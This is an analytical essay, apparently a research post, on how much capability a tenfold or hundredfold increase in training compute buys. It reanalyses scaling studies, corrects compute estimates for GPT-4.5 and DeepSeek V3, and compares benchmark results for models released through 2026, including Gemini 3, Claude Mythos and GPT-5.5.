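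Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2. A model that scores 50% has a ratio of 1. Ten times the compute raises the ratio to 2.2, a score of 69%, and a hundred times the compute raises it to 4.8, a score of 83%. A model that starts at 80% reaches 90% with ten times the compute and 95% with a hundred times.

| Starting score | After 10×, all models | After 100×, all models | After 10×, larger models | After 100×, larger models |
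|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% | 61% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The last two columns use a second estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on 122 models from ten major developers, split at the median amount of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.096 to the log-odds in the lower-compute half and 0.467 in the higher-compute half.

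All these scores are corrected for guessing. MMLU-Pro gives up to ten answers per question, so a model that guesses gets about 10% right. The correction sets that guessing score to zero and leaves a perfect score at 100%. A corrected 50% is about 55% on an ordinary leaderboard, and GPT-4.5's corrected 84.6% is about 86%.

The estimate of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.192, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2. At the low end, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 60%, and at the high end to 76%. The 809 models are also not all independent, because many are adaptations of the same base models. The 770 whose data came from one public leaderboard were built on only 211 base models.

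Mertens and colleagues found that the slope was slightly higher in the later models than in the earliest ones, though not by a statistically significant amount. If larger runs had started to bring smaller gains, the slope should have fallen over the period. But the flatter slope among larger models suggests diminishing returns. Both results could be right if returns fall with size while better methods keep raising them for everyone. They could also both reflect errors in the data, which are worst for the largest models.

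Models also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, company and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, a difference of about 0.8 of a generation under the hundredfold rule. If this variation follows a bell curve and two models' deviations from the trend are unrelated, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same company and period would still score lower about one time in eight. With the slope for larger models, this would happen about one time in four. A single disappointing model is therefore weak evidence about the slope.

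### How much compute the study assigned to GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues analyzed why the corrected score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best of their last. The gain was 2.5 in log-odds. By their estimate, the growth in compute, about 5,000-fold in their data, would have produced a larger gain by itself. Factors specific to the two models reduced the gain by 1.3, so GPT-4.5 appeared to be inefficient even though it was the best model.

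The 5,000-fold growth depends on a figure of 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁷, for GPT-4.5. That is about 13 times the hardware estimate of 3 × 10²⁶. If that figure were right, GPT-4.5 would have used 190 times GPT-4's compute, more than the hundredfold increase that counts as a full generation.

OpenAI did not have the hardware for such a run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same speed, 100,000 chips would have needed more than three years to reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

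The error probably arose because Mertens and colleagues applied the usual formula to total parameters instead of active ones. They give 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek V3, which matches the formula's result for the model's total of about 670 billion parameters. Using the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 19 times less. If they did the same for GPT-4.5, the difference between Lambert's guesses of 5 to 7 trillion total parameters and 600 billion active ones would account for most of the discrepancy.

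Replacing the figure for GPT-4.5 and leaving the other estimates alone changes the breakdown considerably.

| Contribution to the gain, in log-odds | Published, at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Recalculated, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Difference between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 | −0.5 |
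| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute still accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, but GPT-4.5 no longer looks inefficient. The last line before the total compares two models, and much of the −1.3 is because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for a Meta model. GPT-4.5 falls only about 0.5 short of what the published regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, and with the lower compute figure it beats the prediction by about 0.4. A full re-estimate would also change the other terms, including OpenAI's company term, which is based on few models. Even so, the published judgment that GPT-4.5 was inefficient should not count against the rule.

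A rough check supports this. In xAI's comparison table GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, or about 70% after the correction for guessing. GPT-4.5's score is 0.88 higher in log-odds. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 used 6 to 30 times as much. The gain per tenfold increase is then somewhere between 0.6 and 1.1, which is in line with the average for all 809 models. (It includes nine months of better methods, so the part due to compute is smaller.)

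The sizes of closed models raise a second problem. Mertens and colleagues took 16 of these sizes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson who co-wrote the study). He infers sizes from prices, available chips, private information and other clues, including how far a new model's scores have jumped on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. If a high score leads him to estimate a larger model, a regression of scores on size will partly reflect his own assumption that larger models score higher. Epoch AI's list of very large runs has a milder form of this risk, because Epoch AI used benchmark scores to choose which closed models' compute to estimate.

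Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that the sizes were uncertain. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models and reported that compute was still the main source of progress among the best models. But the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, whose compute they had overstated. They credited compute with 1.5 of its gain over Llama 2 70B. If compute is calculated from the active parameters, that contribution falls to about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the 1.8 gain implied by the two models' scores. (The published table lists a total gain of 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2.) The repeated analysis therefore supports their finding about compute less than it seems to.

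Errors in estimated compute probably have less effect on the overall slope of 0.789, since most of the 809 models are small open ones with published sizes. The slope of 0.467 for larger models is more vulnerable because it is based on 61 models, and the 16 closed ones could make up a quarter of them. Overstating compute at the top of the range spreads the same gain in score over a wider range of compute, which would tend to make the slope too flat.

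### The best score a given amount of compute allows

An average over hundreds of models includes many that their developers trained badly or never tuned for the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining and good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 further models.

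For each of six tests, the researchers estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used this instead of the top score because a single result can mislead. For example, an adapted version of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, named "Benchmaxx" by its maker, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

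S-shaped curves in the logarithm of compute fit these upper limits well. To test whether the curves still held for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, in steps from mid-2024 to March 2025.

| Test | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
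| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad exam questions | 56% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some improvement |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Clear improvement |

"Stable" means that the share of later models below the old limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because the test still counts as stable if 4% of new models beat the limit, twice the intended 2%.

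The difference between mathematics and MMLU-Pro helps to explain GPT-4.5's results. Base models already scored close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro, so post-training had little to add, but they scored far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, by the end of the period their data covered, a model with only 13 billion parameters could attain about 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro. A developer can therefore use post-training to make up for a small base model in mathematics, but much less so in broad knowledge. GPT-4.5's clearest lead was likewise in factual recall, and it scored far below a small reasoning model in mathematics.

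These results also limit how far the hundredfold rule applies, because a hundred times more pretraining compute may bring a large gain on one kind of task and almost none on another where smaller models already score near the maximum. When Zhang and colleagues looked at leading models, many of them closed, scores on GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a practice version of the AIME did not.

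But size still mattered for some mathematics. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 had risen over time mainly for those with the most pretraining compute. Improvements in post-training seem to have helped larger base models more. If that continued at greater scale, a large pretraining run could prove more useful after several years of better post-training than it appeared on release.

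The leaderboard data stop far short of GPT-4.5. Among the base models that appear often, the largest have 70 to 72 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 used roughly 50 times as much. Reaching GPT-4.5 therefore means extrapolating the curves over most of a generation. An S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate because its upper limit matters most at high compute, where there are fewest models.

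### Longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), which has no upper limit. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on the grounds that each company had kept its training methods nearly constant while varying compute. They wanted to know whether a given multiple of compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor:

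$$\log Y = \text{constant} + \gamma \log C$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, and the estimated exponent $\gamma$ is about 0.454. Ten times the compute therefore makes the time horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long, and a hundred times the compute makes it about 8 times as long. A single slope shared across the groups compared explained 91% of the variation within them, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

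The rule uses the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as its yardstick. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute, which with the estimated exponent of 0.454 would multiply the time horizon by only 6.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is just over half of the jump, and the rest must have come from better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the growth of METR's time horizons that better methods have made compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, or about 35 times over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. When this is combined with the 67-fold increase in physical compute, the predicted time horizon is 34 times as long, close to the actual 36. They chose the yearly rate to fit the same kind of data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

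If the slope is right, the hundredfold rule overstates the effect of compute alone. A developer who used a hundred times the compute and changed nothing else should expect a little over half the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ten times the compute should bring less than a third of that gain, rather than the half that the rule implies. Achieving the full gain with a hundred times the compute would also take about three years of improvements in methods, which is roughly what OpenAI had between the two models.

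The evidence for the slope is thin, though, with only 30 data points from two model families, and several of those points come from the same models on different benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores. The Llama time horizons come from METR's own tasks but were measured less carefully than in METR's standard tests, and Whitfill and colleagues advise giving the Llama results less weight.

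The gains also levelled off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that this was because Meta trained every size of model on the same text, as the loss calculation for the Llama models would suggest. They replaced each model's compute with the amount a balanced run would have needed to reach the same predicted loss. This raised the share of variation explained from 91% to 95%, and letting the slope fall as compute increased raised it to 97%. Some of the levelling may therefore be real, and the slope at GPT-4.5's scale could be lower than 0.454.

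They mainly wanted to forecast what happens if companies can't keep increasing compute as fast. In their model, compute improves AI through both training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods, so a slowdown affects both. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they expect models to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limit the search for better methods. It would fail if AI systems began to speed up that search by themselves.

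### Why a generation has no fixed size on a test

In all four analyses, performance rises with the logarithm of compute, at least on tests where scores can still improve, and none found a point where the rise stops. All four also show that differences in method affect performance about as much as a sizeable multiple of compute. They provide no common figure for how large a generation's gain should be, partly because most of the tests have a maximum score.

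On such a test, the number of percentage points gained from a hundredfold increase in compute depends on the starting score. With the slope for all models in Mertens and colleagues' data, the increase adds 25 points to a score of 10%, 33 points to a score of 50% and 4 points to a score of 95%. If GPT-4 had raised a score from 50% to 83%, an equally large step in log-odds would take its successor only to 96%. Measured in percentage points, progress would seem to have slowed by more than half, even though both steps greatly reduced the error rate, from 50% to 17% and then from 17% to 4%.

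Log-odds remove this distortion only if a perfect score is possible. Many tests contain questions with a wrong or ambiguous official answer, so even a perfect model would lose some points. Suppose the real maximum is 90% and a model improves from 80% to 85%. The usual calculation compares 80 right with 20 wrong, then 85 right with 15 wrong, and gives a gain of 0.35. Measured against the real maximum, the remaining points fall from 10 to 5, and the gain is 0.75. That is almost the gain Mertens and colleagues found for ten times the compute, while 0.35 is less than half of what they found. An unnoticed maximum below 100% could explain some of the flatter slope among their larger models.

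When researchers estimate the maximum score from data, the result depends on which models are in their sample. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores and got a maximum of 80%, because no model in their sample scored higher. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 passed 80% on the multilingual version of that exam. Gundlach and colleagues point out that models may converge near the top of a test because the test is narrow rather than because the models are really similar.

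Harder tests give models more room to improve, but a model from two generations earlier may do no better than guessing on them. Its score, corrected for guessing, is then close to zero, where a few lucky answers change the log-odds enormously. A test that separates GPT-4 from GPT-4.5 may therefore be useless for separating GPT-3 from GPT-4. Checking the rule means comparing those two steps, and a single exam can seldom measure both.

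The same gain can have a much larger effect on longer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues consider tasks in which a model has to get several steps right in a row. If a task has five independent steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time. At 69% per step it succeeds 15% of the time, and at 83% it succeeds 39% of the time. A hundredfold increase in compute that raises an exam score by two-thirds could therefore make a model more than ten times as likely to finish a five-step task. This may be one reason why time horizons have grown so fast while exam scores have risen slowly towards their limits.

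Loss has no such artificial maximum, though it does have a floor. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the observer would need about 25 tokens to tell a balanced model at GPT-4's compute from one with a hundredth as much. Telling the GPT-4-scale model from one with a hundred times as much compute would take about 57 tokens, and from one with ten times as much, about 95. By this measure, each further generation is harder to detect than the last. The difference isn't necessarily less useful, because the observer compares the models on ordinary text, not on how well they solve problems.

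### What post-training does to the comparisons

All four studies rely mainly on post-trained models. A reader of tmychow's post objected that post-training had become more effective between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on the tests that people cite. The reader wrote that without the base models, it is very hard to know what pretraining contributed.

The resulting error could be in either direction. Developers probably put their best data and most careful tuning into their largest models. If so, the estimated slope includes some of the benefit of that extra work and is too steep. But developers also distill large models into small ones, which makes the small ones look efficient and the slope too flat. Neither Mertens and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could measure how often this happened, so the size of the combined error is unknown.

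Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, from their estimate. This keeps one large change in post-training out of the estimate, but it means the slope of 0.789 describes only models that answer directly, which leading companies were moving away from at the time. When they put the ten models back, progress among the best models depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. GPT-5 would have shifted the result further in the same direction, since Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

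Access to base models would help only if they were trained with the same recipe. Zhang and colleagues compared several companies' official base models and found that those trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones. The best scores after post-training rose more steadily with compute than the base models' scores. A base model may have abilities it doesn't show until it is trained to follow a test's format, and companies differ in how much test-like material they include in pretraining. Even if OpenAI published the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, comparing their scores could mislead unless both models first received the same post-training.

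## Larger pretraining runs from late 2025 to the end of 2026

From November 2025, leading laboratories again credited pretraining with part of the improvement in their best models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that month. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 that month and GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of these models may have used several times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. If so, their results could help test whether the second half of a generation brings the improvement the rule predicts. But they are all reasoning models, so post-training also contributes to their scores.

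### Google's claim about Gemini 3

In a post on X that Kellogg (2025) reproduced on Bluesky, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed Gemini 3's success to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He rejected the popular belief that scaling was over and wrote that the gap between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was "as big as we've ever seen". He still saw a lot of room for better algorithms in post-training.

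The post doesn't mention compute. "Improving pretraining" could mean a larger run, better text or a better network design, and only a larger run would test the hundredfold rule. Vinyals's remark about scaling suggests that size played some part. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) emphasizes method more, and attributes part of the improvement to changes in architecture. It describes a mixture-of-experts model that isn't a modified version of an earlier one, and doesn't give the number of operations, parameters or training tokens.

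Outsiders disagreed about Gemini 3 Pro's size. Kellogg thought it was much larger than its predecessor. He quoted an analysis which found that larger open models tend to give more accurate answers, and that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy suggested it was very large. This is a reasonable inference, since GPT-4.5's clearest gain was also in factual recall, but better training text could have a similar effect.

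An investor's blog post, *gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, claims instead that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 both have one trillion parameters. If so, the title doesn't follow, because a network of the same size takes more compute to train only if it is trained on more text or uses more of its parameters on each token. If neither changed, the improvement came from better methods and isn't evidence about scaling.

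Vinyals's statement is good evidence that Google was still getting large gains from pretraining in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general plateau. But it can't show how much improvement a given multiple of compute brought. Later versions of Gemini 3 Pro can't show this either, because they are all based on the original model, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

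### The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The third column of figures gives the gain over Opus 4.6 in log-odds.

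| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos | Gain in log-odds | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 4.0 | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| GraphWalks (following links through very long inputs) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 1.8 | 21.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.3 | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
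| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 0.9 | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 0.7 | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 0.5 | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.4 | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| MMMLU (multilingual exam questions) | 91.1% | 92.7% | 0.2 | 92.6–93.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

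The mathematics result needs some caution, because the exam has only six problems and two of the three AI models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own. The software results look more reliable, because Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points when Anthropic removed problems that the models might have memorised.

Anthropic also combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the AECI. Its models' scores had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos, which scored above that line. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the bend as before it, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. The error bars are wide because few of the benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model as capable as Mythos.

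*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of these results, converts the jump into time. If the trend bends at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's index rose by 15.7 points a year before that model and 67.4 points a year after it, so two months at the faster rate equal 8.6 months at the slower one. But the analysis also gives the two models' scores, read from Anthropic's chart, as about 153 and 161. That eight-point rise would have taken only about six months at the slower rate. Six months is the safer figure because the faster rate implies a rise of 11 points in two months, more than the chart shows.

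Both figures measure the time between announcements, which can differ greatly from the time spent on development. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6, so it must have developed the two models partly in parallel. Nine days after announcing Mythos, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. The analysis concludes that Mythos was probably an outlier. It also cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. This would explain the pattern, since a larger size would put Mythos above the line without making later models of the old size improve any faster.

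### Estimates of Mythos's training compute

Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos gives no compute figure. The best-known estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated shortly before the announcement that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP. He based this on the company's overall supply of chips. With the central estimate for GPT-4, that is 48 times GPT-4's compute, and the increase in generations is

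$$\frac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{10^{27}}{2.1 \times 10^{25}} \approx 0.84$$

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this estimate, but Greenblatt later lowered it to about 5 × 10²⁶. He started from an Amazon data centre with about 500,000 of the company's Trainium 2 chips, which could together perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ low-precision operations a month. He then supposed that Anthropic had used a third of them for three months, at 30% of their peak speed:

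$$1.7 \times 10^{27} \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.3 \approx 5 \times 10^{26}$$

Vladimir Nesov made a similar calculation for a cluster drawing 300 megawatts. He assumed 40% of peak speed and got 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations over three months. Both calculations show how much compute Anthropic could have used for the run, and the company may have used less.

| Estimate for Mythos (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Generations beyond GPT-4 | Range from the uncertainty about GPT-4 |
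|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| 10²⁷ | 48 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.04 |

If Mythos used 10²⁷ FLOP, it used more than twice as much compute as Grok 3, and Josh You's forecast that no pretraining run would reach that size before 2027 was wrong. If it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 3, it is a little over half a generation beyond GPT-4, and its lead over the models of 2025 must come almost entirely from better methods and post-training.

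Even the higher estimate is not unusual for its date. If GPT-4's compute had grown at the 4.1-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI found for notable models, it would have reached 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also notes that 10²⁷ is roughly on the long-term trend. Compute that follows the trend doesn't by itself explain a capability score above the trend. But Anthropic's earlier models may have used less compute than the trend, in which case Mythos could have been a larger increase over them than the trend alone would give.

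Explaining the jump over Opus 4.6 requires knowing how much compute that model used, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed either. Prices offer a rough clue. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, five times its prices for Opus 4.7. If Mythos is five times as large and both runs were balanced, it took 25 times as much compute, or 0.7 of a generation. The high price may also reflect a shortage of suitable chips, so the real multiple could be much smaller. Nesov guessed that Opus 4 had about 3 trillion parameters and Mythos about 10 trillion. If those runs were balanced, Mythos took 11 times as much compute, or half a generation.

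### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with no inside information, also thought Mythos was a much larger model, with perhaps 10 to 20 trillion parameters. He believed that the larger pretraining run had brought the usual broad but modest gains at a steeply rising cost, and that reinforcement learning on cyberattacks explained the dramatic improvement in security skills.

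Cyberattacks suit this kind of training unusually well. A computer can check whether an attack has worked far more easily than a model can invent one, and models can practise on a huge amount of freely available software. Anthropic had already built the isolated environments where its models learn to program, and had years of experience testing their cyber skills. Millidge thought the results also fitted his explanation, because the gains were largest in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas.

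The rivals' scores partly support him. Mythos gained more in mathematics than on any other test in the table, but still scored only just above GPT-5.4. It was almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA and MMMLU. On these tests Anthropic had mostly caught up with other companies. Mythos clearly led in programming and on GraphWalks, where specialised training could also have helped. Millidge suspected that Anthropic had trained it on artificial tasks similar to GraphWalks.

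The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit his explanation less well. Without tools, Mythos scored 17 points higher than Opus 4.6 and 12 points higher than the best rival listed. The exam covers many academic fields, and learning to attack software should help little with most of them. A larger pretraining run could produce such a broad gain, but so could training in general reasoning.

Greenblatt expected nearly the opposite of what Millidge expected. He thought larger or better pretraining was behind much of the improvement, so the gains should feel especially large on tasks where reinforcement learning helps less. The published scores fit Millidge's prediction better, because the gains are mostly larger where a computer can check the result. However, even if Mythos had far more knowledge than Opus 4.6, the difference would barely show on a knowledge test where both score above 90%.

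The two explanations can also be combined. Greenblatt expected better pretraining to multiply the effect of reinforcement learning, which fits Zhang and colleagues' results for hard mathematics. If he is right, there is no single correct way to divide the jump between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. It said this to show that AI tools hadn't caused the acceleration, so "human research" could cover a better pretraining recipe, new post-training or the work needed to make a larger run succeed. The statement still suggests that extra compute did not fully explain the gains.

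Millidge also predicted that, within a year of the announcement, developers could use similar training to give existing open models about the same cyber skills. If they do so with much smaller base models, those skills did not require a very large pretraining run. If smaller models fall well short after similar training, that would be evidence that base model size matters.

### GPT-5.5 and what later training adds

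OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified it as the model the company had been calling Spud. In a remark quoted on the podcast CoRecursive, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train" that brought together about two years of research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* made a stronger claim than Brockman, whose description leaves open whether OpenAI trained other new base models between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Nesov thought GPT-5.4 might be one.

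OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) names the hardware, Nvidia's racks of 72 closely connected chips, but gives no figure for compute. These are some of the company's scores.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| GDPval (professional tasks, wins or ties) | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% |

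The gains are smaller than those from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, especially on SWE-bench Pro. This is weak evidence about pretraining because outsiders don't know whether GPT-5.5's run was larger than the one behind GPT-5.4, or by how much. GPT-5.4 may also have benefited from more rounds of post-training on a base model that OpenAI already knew well.

GPT-5.5 may be more useful to compare with GPT-4.5. Nesov guessed that the two models were about the same size and might even share a base model. Brockman's description of a new pretraining run makes a shared base unlikely, but the sizes could still be similar. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output, twice as much as GPT-5.4 and close to the price of Claude Opus 4.7. The new racks also had enough memory to run a model of GPT-4.5's estimated size efficiently.

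If Nesov is right about the size, the difference between the two models shows how much 14 months of progress in reinforcement learning and other methods improved what OpenAI could do with a model of GPT-4.5's scale. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 would complete half of the tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed 73.1% of an internal set of programming tasks with a median estimated completion time of 20 hours for a person. The tests differ, and OpenAI chose and ran the second one itself, but the choice of test alone can't easily explain a fortyfold difference in task length.

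A GPT-5.5 of that size would also support the view that hardware was the main reason OpenAI didn't build a reasoning model on GPT-4.5 in 2025. A new pretraining run at OpenAI, whatever its size, fits Bob McGrew's forecast that pretraining would become attractive again.

The evidence about GPT-5.5's size is indirect, however. The model costs developers a fifteenth as much as GPT-4.5 for input and a fifth as much for output, and it generates each token as quickly as GPT-5.4. This could also mean that the network is much smaller. OpenAI instead attributes the speed to designing the model and its hardware together and to sharing work among the chips more efficiently. Outsiders can tell little about a model's size from such clues. Nesov put the original GPT-5 at 300 to 900 billion parameters, while another commentator used similar evidence to argue for about 2 trillion.

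### Index scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a comparison of OpenAI's models over a longer period. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored about 10 points higher. The fourth column gives the compute each score would imply if compute explained all of that gain and every further tenfold increase also added 10.2 points. The last column gives the compute that the old naming convention would require.

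| Model | ECI | Points above GPT-4 | Multiple of GPT-4's compute implied by the score | Multiple implied by the version number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136 | 10.2 | 10 (by assumption) | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 24.2 | About 240 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 41.2 | About 11,000 | 10,000 |

Astra's score coincidentally falls almost exactly where the hundredfold rule would place a model two generations beyond GPT-4. Two generations would require ten thousand times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a cluster like the one in Nesov's 300-megawatt calculation would need about 40 years to perform that many operations.

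GPT-5's score would imply that it used about 240 times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. It scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out just over five months earlier. GPT-4.5 had scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4, even with a larger pretraining run and two years of better methods. We therefore can't infer the size of a model's pretraining run from a high score. These four scores also begin with GPT-4, so we can't use them to check whether later gains match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

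Mythos is not in the table because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's. For Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Epoch AI's scores are each about 2.4 points higher than the scores read from Anthropic's chart. If the same difference held for Mythos, its ECI would be about 163.5, but scores this high depend heavily on which difficult benchmarks the index includes.

Without compute figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much these models gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Mythos leads Opus 4.6 by about eight points, and the calculation divides that lead by the number of tenfold increases between them. If Mythos used three times as much compute as Opus 4.6, it gained 17 points per tenfold increase, well above the 10 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If it used 11 times as much, the gain is 8 points, and if it used 25 times as much, the gain is 6. Returns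 from larger runs could therefore have either risen or fallen. These figures also wrongly attribute to compute the gains that came from Anthropic's researchers and post-training. Google and OpenAI haven't published compute figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 either. The calculation for Astra would require the training compute of both Astra and GPT-5, and OpenAI has never published GPT-5's.
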